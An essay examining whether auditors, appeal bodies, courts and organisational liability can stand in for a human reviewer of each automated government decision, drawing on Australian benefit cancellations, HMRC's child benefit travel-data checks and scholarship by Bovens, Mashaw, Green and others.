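# Institutional accountability in place of a human decision-maker in each case

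## What accountability requires and what a human reviewer contributes

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide questions about individual people, such as whether a claimant keeps a benefit, an applicant gets a loan, or a post stays online. The software may be a machine-learning model or a list of fixed rules. A decision is automated when it takes effect without a human judging that person's case. One common safeguard is a human reviewer who considers each case before the decision takes effect and can change the outcome. Another is to hold the organisation accountable through institutions such as auditors, appeal bodies and courts. Whether these institutions could replace the reviewer depends on what the reviewer contributes.

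In Australia, people who claim income support while out of work must apply for jobs, attend appointments and so on. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, someone who keeps failing to do so loses one week's payment, then two weeks', and then has the payment cancelled. Until April 2022 the law required cancellation at that last step unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances, but nobody changed the software. An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided only whether the excuse was reasonable. If it was not, the officer recorded the failure and the computer cancelled the payment at once. So no human decided whether to cancel, although an officer handled every case. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted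 Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost their payments this way before the head of the employment department paused such cancellations in July 2024.

### Who answers, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

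In the Australian case, the law treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's Secretary, its most senior official. In practice, many people contributed to the conduct. The department's policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia asked what the change would mean, then accepted the department's assurance that nothing would change. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can deal with it by treating the organisation itself as the actor, by holding the top official responsible for everything, by holding every member responsible, or by judging each official on what he or she did. Courts and administrative forums often treat the organisation as the actor because they then don't have to work out which official did what.

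The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and a Senate committee both served as forums. The department explained that it had meant the amendment to match existing practice. The Ombudsman asked for evidence of how the department had consulted on the change, received little, and concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law. An ombudsman can usually only make recommendations, but Bovens still counts such a body as a forum because the consequences may come from elsewhere, such as a parliament that puts pressure on a minister.

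Some consequences followed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced money for compensation, and human decision-makers who would weigh matters such as the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. In August 2026 the Secretary, Simon Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, kept cancellations for persistent failures on hold until those safeguards were in place. The department resumed two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026 and expects the rest to follow in early 2027. So every element of the definition is present, though the Ombudsman's finding came more than three years after the first unlawful cancellations. The job seekers fared worse as a forum, because no one had considered whether to cancel and so no one could tell them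 why cancellation was the right response in their case.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from publishing information, consultation and control. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting people in advance lets them influence a decision but does not give them an account of it afterwards. Control is broader than accountability, since it includes orders and budget limits, which direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify anything. A reviewer who overrides the system, replacing its result with a different one, exercises control in this sense. The override may spare someone a wrong decision, but it does not by itself require anyone to explain that decision.

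### What the human is there to do

Rules that call for a human often leave the purpose unstated. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes that a person involved in a particular algorithmic decision might serve. The last column below compares each purpose with Bovens's definition, a comparison that is not in the paper.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Accountability function? |
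|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general rule to unusual circumstances, counteract bias | No: control over the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | No: control |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Yes: the explanation |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the affected person as a person | No: a separate value |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Yes, if the person had real power |
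| Stand-in | Signal that someone has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slow decisions down | No, though it leaves time for questions |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Only if the person passes on real reasons |

Correcting errors is the most familiar of these contributions. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. As Crootof and colleagues recount, an audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The gap suggests that reviewers caught many errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with, and 44% is still a very bad error rate for accusations of fraud.

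The roles also call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its output, but need not be able to alter it. Someone may also be given responsibility for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be fair if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. But organisations can also give responsibility to someone who has none of these. That person becomes a "liability sponge", who absorbs blame, or a "moral crumple zone", who bears the consequences of a failure and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. If a forum holds only that person to account, it has someone to punish but gets no explanation from those who could have prevented the harm.

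A human reviewer's contribution to dignity is harder to classify. On the strong view, the presence of a human is itself a form of respect, whatever the reviewer achieves. On the weaker view, respect lies in what the reviewer makes possible, such as a hearing or an answer, so the reviewer's role in respecting dignity overlaps with the role of giving reasons.

### Five institutional instruments

A British case from 2025 involved versions of all five instruments. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, matched child benefit records against airline passenger data to find claimants who had moved abroad. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of continuing work in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the wider rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the process because it judged the work too complicated for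 them. It then opened 23,794 enquiries, stopping payment at the start of each. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) does not call these automated decisions, but the remaining early checks, such as whether the claimant had died, did not test where a living claimant resided.

An impact assessment is a written account of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards. The organisation that plans to use the system normally writes it beforehand, based on its own designs and forecasts. The assessment cannot stop a system unless someone with authority reads it and refuses approval. In its equality impact assessment, HMRC predicted that eligible families would lose payments for a time, and described the effect on them as a small administrative burden. Staff later decided at a workshop to drop the payroll check, without formally assessing the risk.

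An audit examines a system, or a sample of its decisions, against a stated standard. The auditor must not be one of the people who run the system, and usually works from files, data and interviews during or after its use. Auditors can expose a fault but can seldom order a remedy. HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The National Audit Office calculated that 38% of the matches investigated in the rollout proved ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot, but warned that changes in the process make the two figures hard to compare. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that an agency test its system as part of its ordinary work, by setting aside a random set of cases for humans to decide and comparing the results with the machine's.

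Organisational liability puts the legal duty to pay for harm, or to undo it, on the organisation rather than its staff. A court or regulator applies it after the event, using evidence from both sides, and can compel payment. HMRC's compensation was a weaker form of accountability because it was paid under HMRC's own redress policy. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 claimants.

When an affected person challenges a decision, an appeal body can reconsider the case using the file and whatever that person adds, and can substitute its own decision. Child benefit claimants could ask HMRC to reconsider, or appeal. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in recommendations on the US government's use of automated systems, add that challenges can reveal faults that affect many people. But an appeal body hears only from those who come forward.

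Public reporting means publishing registers, statistics or reasons so that outsiders can see which systems an organisation uses and with what results. It can happen at any stage, but it only has an effect if some forum takes up the information. The government said in a written answer (UK Parliament, 2025) that HMRC had left out the payroll check to streamline the process. HMRC later told the National Audit Office that staffing was a key driver. The two explanations are compatible, but the second is much more useful for preventing a repeat, and it emerged when auditors could ask questions.

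### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

In the fullest form of human involvement, a person decides every case before anything happens to the claimant. Under review on appeal, the system's result takes effect and a person looks at it only if someone objects. Under purely system-level oversight, people examine the design, the totals and the error rates, but no individual cases. All three may appear in official documents as "human oversight". The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

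The timing of a check matters as much as its presence. HMRC moved its payroll check to after the payment had stopped, so families had to prove where they lived while they went without the money. In the Australian process, an officer handled each file, so every case would have looked like a human decision on an organisation chart. But the officer did not decide whether to cancel, which was the question the law had left open.

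### Systematic error, isolated error and automation bias

An isolated error arises from the facts of one case, as when a clerk mistypes a claimant's number, while a systematic error comes from a rule, a dataset or a model and so recurs across many cases. In HMRC's rollout, for example, the data match flagged some people as possibly living abroad because they had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland, crossing a land border where no airline recorded their return.

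The distinction affects who is likely to notice an error. A reviewer who sees one such traveller can restore one payment, but may never learn that there are hundreds more unless someone collects the corrections. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) argues for searching an agency's records for recurring flaws instead of relying on appeals to fix mistakes one at a time. Checks across the whole system can also miss errors. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in law, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought these checks were unlikely to catch the unlawful cancellations because the agency assumed the automation was lawful. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else.

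Appeals can correct individual decisions or expose faults in the system. An essay in the online magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, distinguishes the complaint that a system has misclassified one person from the complaint that the system itself does not work properly, and favours a right of appeal based on the second. Gules-Guctas analysed 71 US court dockets on benefit algorithms and traced the errors to flawed data, design choices and the limits of the systems, rather than to isolated glitches. However, a mistake that affects only one person is less likely to reach a court, so lawsuits are a selective sample.

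Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, count it among the risks of partly automated government decisions. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people given direct answers came to rely on them more over time and then missed even obvious errors.

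A reviewer who approves whatever the system proposes adds little beyond a signature, and the EDPS regards such a process as effectively automated. Reviewers may do this because of bias, because they lack the expertise to disagree, or because they fear the consequences if they overrule the system and it proves right. Training might help with bias, but it would not have helped the Australian officers, because their software gave them no point at which to exercise their discretion.

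Several kinds of evidence bear on how far institutions can take the reviewer's place. The arguments for making institutions the main safeguard and for keeping a person in each case come first, followed by the statutes and rulings that require human involvement or accept something else. Experiments and compliance studies then test whether the instruments work and whether organisations use them. Appeal statistics, court records and public inquiries document what happened when decisions went wrong. The most direct test is Australia's aged care programme, which removed its reviewers' power to override.

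## Arguments that institutions can carry the accountability

The case for relying on institutions predates automated decisions. It developed in the 1970s, when officials still judged every claim in American benefit programmes, and was first made against appeal hearings.

### Quality control in place of appeals

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. The Court assumed that officials decide more accurately when claimants can present evidence and contest the case against them. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied benefit agencies, thought this assumption failed in programmes with very large caseloads. As Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer recount in *The New Due Process* (2026), Mashaw's "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974) pointed out that a hearing suits a claimant who is assertive, knows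 the programme and can assemble facts, or who has help from someone who can. Few claimants fitted that description. In a 1965 study that Marcus and colleagues cite, only two of several hundred people denied aid knew enough about hearings to use one.

Appeals cannot correct many errors if hardly anyone appeals. When the US government set up appeals for its old-age insurance scheme in 1940, it expected between 5,000 and 20,000 hearing requests a year. Burton, in *The Appeals System in Old-Age and Survivors Insurance*, counted slightly fewer than 1,000 a year, never more than 0.2% of benefit applications. The percentage somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it includes applicants who received their benefits and had nothing to appeal.

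Mashaw argued that agencies should look for their own mistakes instead of waiting for claimants to point them out, in a 1973 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) made this official advice. It recommended that agencies set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, measure decisions against them continuously, and use the results to improve. Agencies should be able to score the decision itself, the gathering of evidence and the procedure separately, and to trace each result to an office or official. Managers can then retrain the staff of an office that keeps refusing claims on too little evidence, but if every office makes the same mistake, the instructions are probably at fault. An appeal body that hears one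 case at a time can't easily tell whether a mistake is confined to one office or common to all of them.

Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, considered how much an agency should spend on making accurate decisions. An average disability claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so one extra percentage point of accuracy would be worth $300 a case, enough to justify spending 60% more on decisions. But Mashaw doubted this calculation, because a payment to the wrong person moves money without destroying it. The harm from an error depends on how far the claimant is from the legal threshold. Refusing someone who is gravely ill is a serious error, while in a borderline case either answer may be defensible. Quality control should therefore concentrate on clear errors, and a simple error rate can mislead because it counts clear and borderline errors alike. Consistency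 is a separate goal. A quota that made every judge grant about 35% of claims would nearly eliminate the differences between judges, but claimants would then have to compete for a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies.

Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) defended the internal management of the Social Security disability programme as a form of justice in its own right. Lawyers who concentrated on hearings and judicial review had a "sure instinct for the capillary", a phrase quoted in Greenberg's *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (1984). Greenberg, an administrative law judge who heard these appeals, thought the book dangerous. He objected that the agency interpreted statutes without following public rule-making procedures and defied courts that read them differently. Quality control does little to correct this, because it usually measures decisions against the agency's own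 instructions. Services Australia's checks on cancelled payments had the same weakness forty years later.

Greenberg also denied that appeals were marginal. Judges were awarding benefits in more than 53% of the cases they heard, though the rates of individual judges ranged from 10% to 90%. These figures support both sides, since many refusals were overturned on appeal but the outcome depended heavily on the judge.

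Another objection is that quality control may not improve quality. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, found that a review programme for American veterans' appeals failed by its own measure and served mainly to reassure Congress.

Even if it works, Mashaw's argument does not justify removing human reviewers. He compared statistical checks with hearings in a system where an official had already considered each claim. His 1983 proposals included more human contact: interviews when the agency reconsidered a claim, representation at public expense, and panels of professionals. Marcus and colleagues, who revive his ideas for today's crowded civil courts, likewise want management to supplement hearings, and would keep hearings where people can make real use of them.

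### Discretion moves to the designers

Automation strengthens Mashaw's case in one respect, because it changes who exercises discretion. A "street-level bureaucrat" is an official, such as a social worker, who deals directly with the public and has some discretion in applying the rules. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, observed that in some large agencies these officials had disappeared, and the key people were now the system analysts and software designers.

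A judgement built into a system's design applies to every case the system handles. An officer who wrongly took a missing return flight as a sign of emigration would have harmed the families in one caseload. The same assumption was built into the matching process for British child benefit, where it affected travellers across the whole scheme. A person who reviews individual files comes too late to question the assumption, but auditors and impact assessors can examine it directly.

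Designers may unintentionally change a rule when they translate it into code. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) proposes that investigators test the rules inside automated systems, as a partial replacement for the adversarial procedures that automation has made ineffective.

Bovens and Zouridis thought that software had made the application of the law almost perfect, a view that Michigan's fraud program later showed to be far too optimistic. But they also asked how a system-level agency could be fair in difficult cases. Designers write rules for situations they can foresee. If the rules don't cover a claimant's circumstances, an audit of the design may reveal the gap, but someone still has to decide that claim.

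### A worked comparison

Much depends on the kind of error. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong.

If 2,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who looks at every case and catches 30% of the errors corrects 600. If 5% of the wronged people appeal and 60% of those 100 appeals succeed, the appeal body corrects 60.

If an agency decides 2% of its 100,000 cases wrongly, auditors who examine 300 random cases have a 99.8% chance of encountering at least one error, because the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. They should expect to find only about six errors, and correcting just those six would achieve very little. But if they trace half of all the errors to one faulty rule, the agency can correct 1,000 cases by repairing the rule and running the cases again.

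| Safeguard | Cases examined | Corrected if half the errors come from one rule | Corrected if every error is isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in each case | 100,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Audit of a random sample | 300, plus the re-run | about 1,000 | about 6 |
| Appeals | 100 | 60 | 60 |

When errors are systematic, the audit catches the most, followed by the reviewer and then appeals. The order changes to reviewer, appeals, audit when errors are isolated. Under these assumptions, the reviewer catches 30% of errors, so the audit catches more than the reviewer once a single discoverable rule accounts for more than 30% of them.

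It is harder for auditors to notice the rule than to find a single error it causes. If the rule causes errors in 1% of all decisions, a sample of 300 has about an 80% chance of containing two or more of them. In the other 20% of samples, the auditors see one or none and could easily miss the pattern. A sample this small also gives an imprecise estimate of the overall error rate: six errors in 300 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. An agency that wants to know whether its system is getting better or worse needs a larger audit.

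The table makes the audit look better than it is in two ways. First, re-running the cases helps only if the agency has the information that the correct rule requires. A second run on the same airline data would not have helped the families who came home to Northern Ireland by land. Second, the audit usually comes after the harm. The 600 people a reviewer protects never lose their money, while the 1,000 the audit helps may go without theirs for months.

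The table may understate the value of appeals. About 50 of the 100 appeals would concern the faulty rule, far more examples than the auditors saw. An appeal body that compared its cases could discover the pattern and ask the agency to re-run the rest. An agency can also combine safeguards. If the audit removes 1,000 errors and a reviewer catches 30% of the remaining 1,000, together they correct 1,300.

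### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2022) goes further than Mashaw, arguing that governments should stop treating the human in each case as the central safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green looked for documents that discuss human oversight, so these counts describe the form such policies take, not how common they are.

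The first flaw he finds is that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Police in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges disagreed with their risk-assessment tools, they often detained defendants whom the tools recommended for release. Policies that call for meaningful oversight require people to understand the system, weigh all the relevant information, and have the authority to disagree. Judges already have that authority. In experiments, explanations have led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias has persisted after training.

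When most decisions are already correct, a reviewer who wrongly reverses even a small share of them can add more errors than they remove. In the invented example, a reviewer who corrects 600 errors but reverses 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions creates 980 new errors. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer must wrongly reverse no more than about six correct decisions in every thousand.

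The second flaw Green identifies follows from the first. An ineffective safeguard makes a poor system easier to adopt, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's faults, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to use a tool that never changes a sentence, and if COMPAS does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

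He proposes a two-stage process in place of a general rule that a human must be present. In the first stage, the agency has to justify the system in writing. It must show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a ban on police facial recognition, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. Trust here depends on rigorous testing and openness about code and data, and the standard rises with the stakes. The answers lead to four arrangements:

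| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans alone decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to combine people with an algorithm, it must also show that the combination works. Green would have developers test this in the laboratory, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would monitor how staff respond to the system, including whether their overrides differ by race.

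The second stage is democratic approval. The agency publishes its justification and cannot use the system until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains its response.

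These arguments do not support simply removing the human. Green rejects that option outright, and three of the four cells in his table keep humans as the main decision-makers. An algorithm may run largely alone only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. People still make decisions that need a lot of discretion, however accurate the algorithm becomes.

A lot therefore depends on who fills in the table and when. Australia's payment cancellations moved from the left column to the right when the law changed in April 2022. No one was adopting a new system then, so approving systems before adoption would not by itself have caught the change.

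Green also holds human oversight to a higher standard of evidence than his own alternative. He wants agencies to presume that reviewers are ineffective until experiments prove otherwise, but he defends public approval by analogy with existing procedures and concedes that getting the public properly involved is an unsolved problem. A council may approve a bad system as readily as a tired official approves a bad recommendation. The evidence on reviewers is also mixed, and Green himself cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His argument is stronger as a criticism of policies that assume reviewers will be effective than as a prediction that no reviewer can be.

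### Organisations as responsible agents

Green wants agency leaders to answer for the systems they adopt. But sometimes no one, including the leaders, knew enough to be seriously at fault. Courts and other forums find it convenient to treat the organisation as the actor. Some philosophers go further and think an organisation can itself be responsible.

Philip Pettit argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is better, and has enough control to act on that judgement. He thinks an organisation can meet these conditions through its procedures for gathering information, forming a view and acting on it.

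An institution's view need not match the views of its members. Suppose three managers agree to suspend a benefits system if it is faulty and the fault is harming claimants. The first believes both things, the second believes only that the system is faulty, and the third believes only that claimants are being harmed. Two of the three accept each point, so deciding each point by majority vote leads to suspension, even though two of the three would have kept the system running if asked directly. The decision comes from the group's procedure, and nobody can infer it from the managers' separate opinions on whether to suspend the system.

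Pettit also argues on practical grounds that if only individuals could be responsible, people could arrange their work so that an organisation did serious harm and no one in it was culpable enough to answer for it. The Australian department came close to this without planning it, because its policy team and its lawyers each lacked a different piece of knowledge. But the department as a whole faced a grave choice about people's income, had access to both pieces, and could stop the cancellations, as its Secretary eventually did. It therefore met Pettit's conditions for responsibility, even if each official had a partial excuse. The officials may still have to answer for their own parts.

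Christian List, who has written with Pettit on group agency, compared organisations with AI systems in the 2021 article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Both can pursue goals and affect the world without being individual humans, and List tentatively accepts that an AI system could one day be a responsible agent too. Until then, he argues, regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone else has accepted liability for them. For a program that matches flight records or cancels payments, the organisation that runs it would naturally take on that liability.

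Critics reply that an organisation has no conscience and cannot feel blame, so holding it responsible is a figure of speech. This objection matters less for accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires explanation and consequences but not remorse. Making the consequences effective is a harder problem, because a fine reduces a private insurer's profits but a benefits agency pays it out of public money. For public bodies, an order to stop a practice or decide the cases again may be more effective than a fine. Philosophers also dispute whether organisational responsibility closes every "responsibility gap", meaning a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed.

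### Courts that defer to audits

To judge an organisation, a court needs evidence of how its systems work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a trap in which governments need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but gaining it makes their work harder for courts, legislatures and the public to follow. AI could make this worse. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

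Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law. One is a "Model and System Dossier", which would record the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system behind an agency's action. The dossier would join the administrative record, the file that a court examines when someone challenges the action. Another change would apply when an update alters a model so much that the agency has in effect amended the rule it applies. The agency would then have to go through a new legal process, as it would for any other amendment.

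The third change is "deference to audit". For decades, American courts deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. Caputo would have judges give more deference to agencies that have soundly audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Judges can verify whether an agency has done this. One evaluation can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the caseload. In the invented example, an audit of 300 files can likewise lead to 1,000 corrections.

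If the trigger responds only to changes in the model, it would have missed the change in Australian law. A new data source or a different group of claimants can also make an unchanged system wrong, so an agency would have to reopen its audit on those occasions too.

A more basic problem with deference is that an audit can't settle an individual case. If it shows that 98% of decisions are correct, a court may have good reason to leave the system running, but poor reason to reject the claim of a person in the other 2%. And if courts review an agency more leniently after a favourable audit, the agency has a motive to choose an easy test. In the veterans' programme, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) concluded from internal records that meeting the official measure of accuracy worked against correcting errors, so a court that deferred to that measure would have relied on a misleading number.

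It is more useful to divide the checking among people with different interests than to add another auditor, who would also need auditing. An outside body could draw the sample, claimants' representatives could see the method and the results, and a court could still examine the audit itself. Ames and colleagues also favour a mixture of outside intervention, oversight by those affected and internal management. The random set of human-decided cases that Engstrom and Ho proposed would add a benchmark that does not come from the system under test, but to produce it an agency has to keep staff who can still decide a case without the system's help.

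## Arguments that something is lost without a person in each case

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her federal housing assistance because of an automated background check that used data from the web. One conscientious person later looked into the result and found the check had flagged her by mistake. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) retells this story, which comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, because it shows so well why people want a human to decide. He then argues that it does not justify a right to a human decision.

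An audit or an appeal might have corrected the mistake too. But defenders of human reviewers think that even if institutions corrected just as many errors, people in Taylor's position would lose an answer from someone who had weighed the case, judgement that fits the individual, an official who could refuse to apply an unjust rule, and a person to hold responsible. Institutions might supply some of these, and the reviewers agencies now employ may not supply them.

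### An answer from someone who weighed the case

Answerability is the duty of whoever made a decision, or stands behind it, to give the person affected reasons for it. Its defenders value it whether or not it changes the result. Huq cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who sees giving reasons as a form of respect that invites the other person to reply. An official who had weighed Taylor's application could have told her what counted against it, listened to her and reconsidered. A computer-generated letter could list the same facts, but no one would have judged them good enough reasons to refuse her.

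European law now requires some organisations to give reasons whether or not a person considered the case. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that restricts someone's post to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and why the post fell under it. The company must also say whether it used automation and how the user can seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* cites studies that found large differences in what platforms submit to the EU's public database of these statements. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people subject to automated decisions based on personal data can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats Edwards and Veale's 2017 point that even an accurate explanation does little for someone who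 cannot use it to contest the decision. In India, for instance, that person may be reading it in a second language on a basic phone.

Better drafting could close that gap, but it is harder to make up for no one having weighed the case. An agency can appoint officials who can answer questions after a decision and withdraw it. If the result depends by law on a few facts, such an official can explain the decision fully. But no one had decided whether to cancel the Australian job seekers' payments, so an official who answered for a cancellation would have been considering the question for the first time, after the person had lost the money.

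Officials often fail to give reasons as well. Huq notes that police stop people in the street and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, typically without explaining why. A criminal court may baffle an untrained defendant as much as an algorithm would. Meeting an official can also be degrading, since it means having a powerful stranger examine one's failings and perhaps take a dislike to one. Huq suggests that many people would keep more dignity with an impersonal machine. He also argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which designers supplied in advance when they chose the data and the goal.

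The designers' reasons may explain why a system treats a certain kind of record as a warning sign, but not why the record justified refusing Taylor, whom the system had flagged by mistake. If officials often give no reasons, they may be unreliable as a safeguard, but reasons are still just as valuable to the people who don't receive them.

### Justice for the individual case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can serve it. A statistical model generalises from earlier cases, so on this view making it more accurate brings it no closer to individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms in courts draw their authority from patterns in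 a population, while the law has drawn its authority from careful evaluation of the individual. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision.

A practical argument is that no policy covers every situation, so an official or an algorithm has to fill the gaps. *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019) compares how they do this. An algorithm given a case unlike any in its training data must still generalise from that data, whereas an official can ask the claimant a question or consider the policy's purpose.

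Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, try to protect people whom a rule does not fit without requiring a human decision-maker. They argue that no one should presume a rule suits a particular person merely because it is accurate on average, and that a decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception before using the rule to inflict serious harm. Their precedent comes from American death penalty law, where the Supreme Court in 1976 rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime.

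Cen and Raghavan ask the decision-maker to consider potential harm, individualisation and uncertainty. The potential harm determines how much care the case needs. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. Uncertainty is what remains unknown, and more information does not always reduce it. A medical model that compares a patient with similar past patients will find fewer matches as it includes more details. Some outcomes also cannot be known in advance. For example, no information about a newborn could justify confining the child for life on a prediction that they will commit murder.

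They give no formula for balancing harm against uncertainty, but an agency might do it by comparing the expected harm of each decision. Suppose wrongly refusing a claim is nine times as bad as wrongly paying one. If the system is 80% sure that a claimant is ineligible, refusing has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and paying has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the agency should pay. Refusing is better only when the system is more than 90% sure.

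Software can apply a threshold like this, and Cen and Raghavan allow the final decision-maker to be an algorithm. They also want people to be able to challenge a decision without proving it wrong. A coin toss would sometimes reach the right result, but no one should use it for a serious decision. Under their proposal, the claimant would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would take too many resources or hurt other people, and the claimant could answer with a workable alternative.

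The weakness of this approach is that a system can be wrong without flagging the case as uncertain. In HMRC's flight records, families who came home to Northern Ireland by land looked just like emigrants, so a system could have classed them as emigrants with high confidence. An official with the same file would have made the same mistake. Asking the families before stopping their payments would have helped. An agency can do that by letter, without assigning a reviewer to every match, as long as a competent person or system reads the replies.

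Cen and Raghavan thought humans were much better than data-driven rules at using unexpected information, because most such rules accept only a fixed set of inputs. That fairly described scoring systems in 2022, but current language models can read a letter about circumstances no designer foresaw. The case for human judgement now depends less on what information a machine can use and more on whether people are owed another person's judgement even when a machine would weigh the same facts equally well.

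Front-line officials do not reliably provide individual justice. *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka 2017) draws on Zacka's eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On Zacka's first day, the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments, at one of the busiest times of year for heating assistance. A man with two screaming children lost his temper when he heard this. Zacka thought of dropping everything to help him, then of putting him in his place, but finally stared at him blankly and said, "I'm sorry, but I'm just doing my job." That afternoon a case manager mentioned that Zacka could send her people without appointments if they seemed to need it. From then on Zacka had some discretion, and could conceal it by saying the same thing.

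Zacka argues that public policy depends on officials who can be fair, responsive, respectful and efficient all at once, but that their working conditions wear down this ability. They cope through what Zacka calls moral specialisation, in which some become indifferent and others become enforcers or caregivers. A claimant's treatment therefore depends partly on which official handles the case. Binns argues that if an agency applies human judgement to some cases and not others, individual justice becomes unequal.

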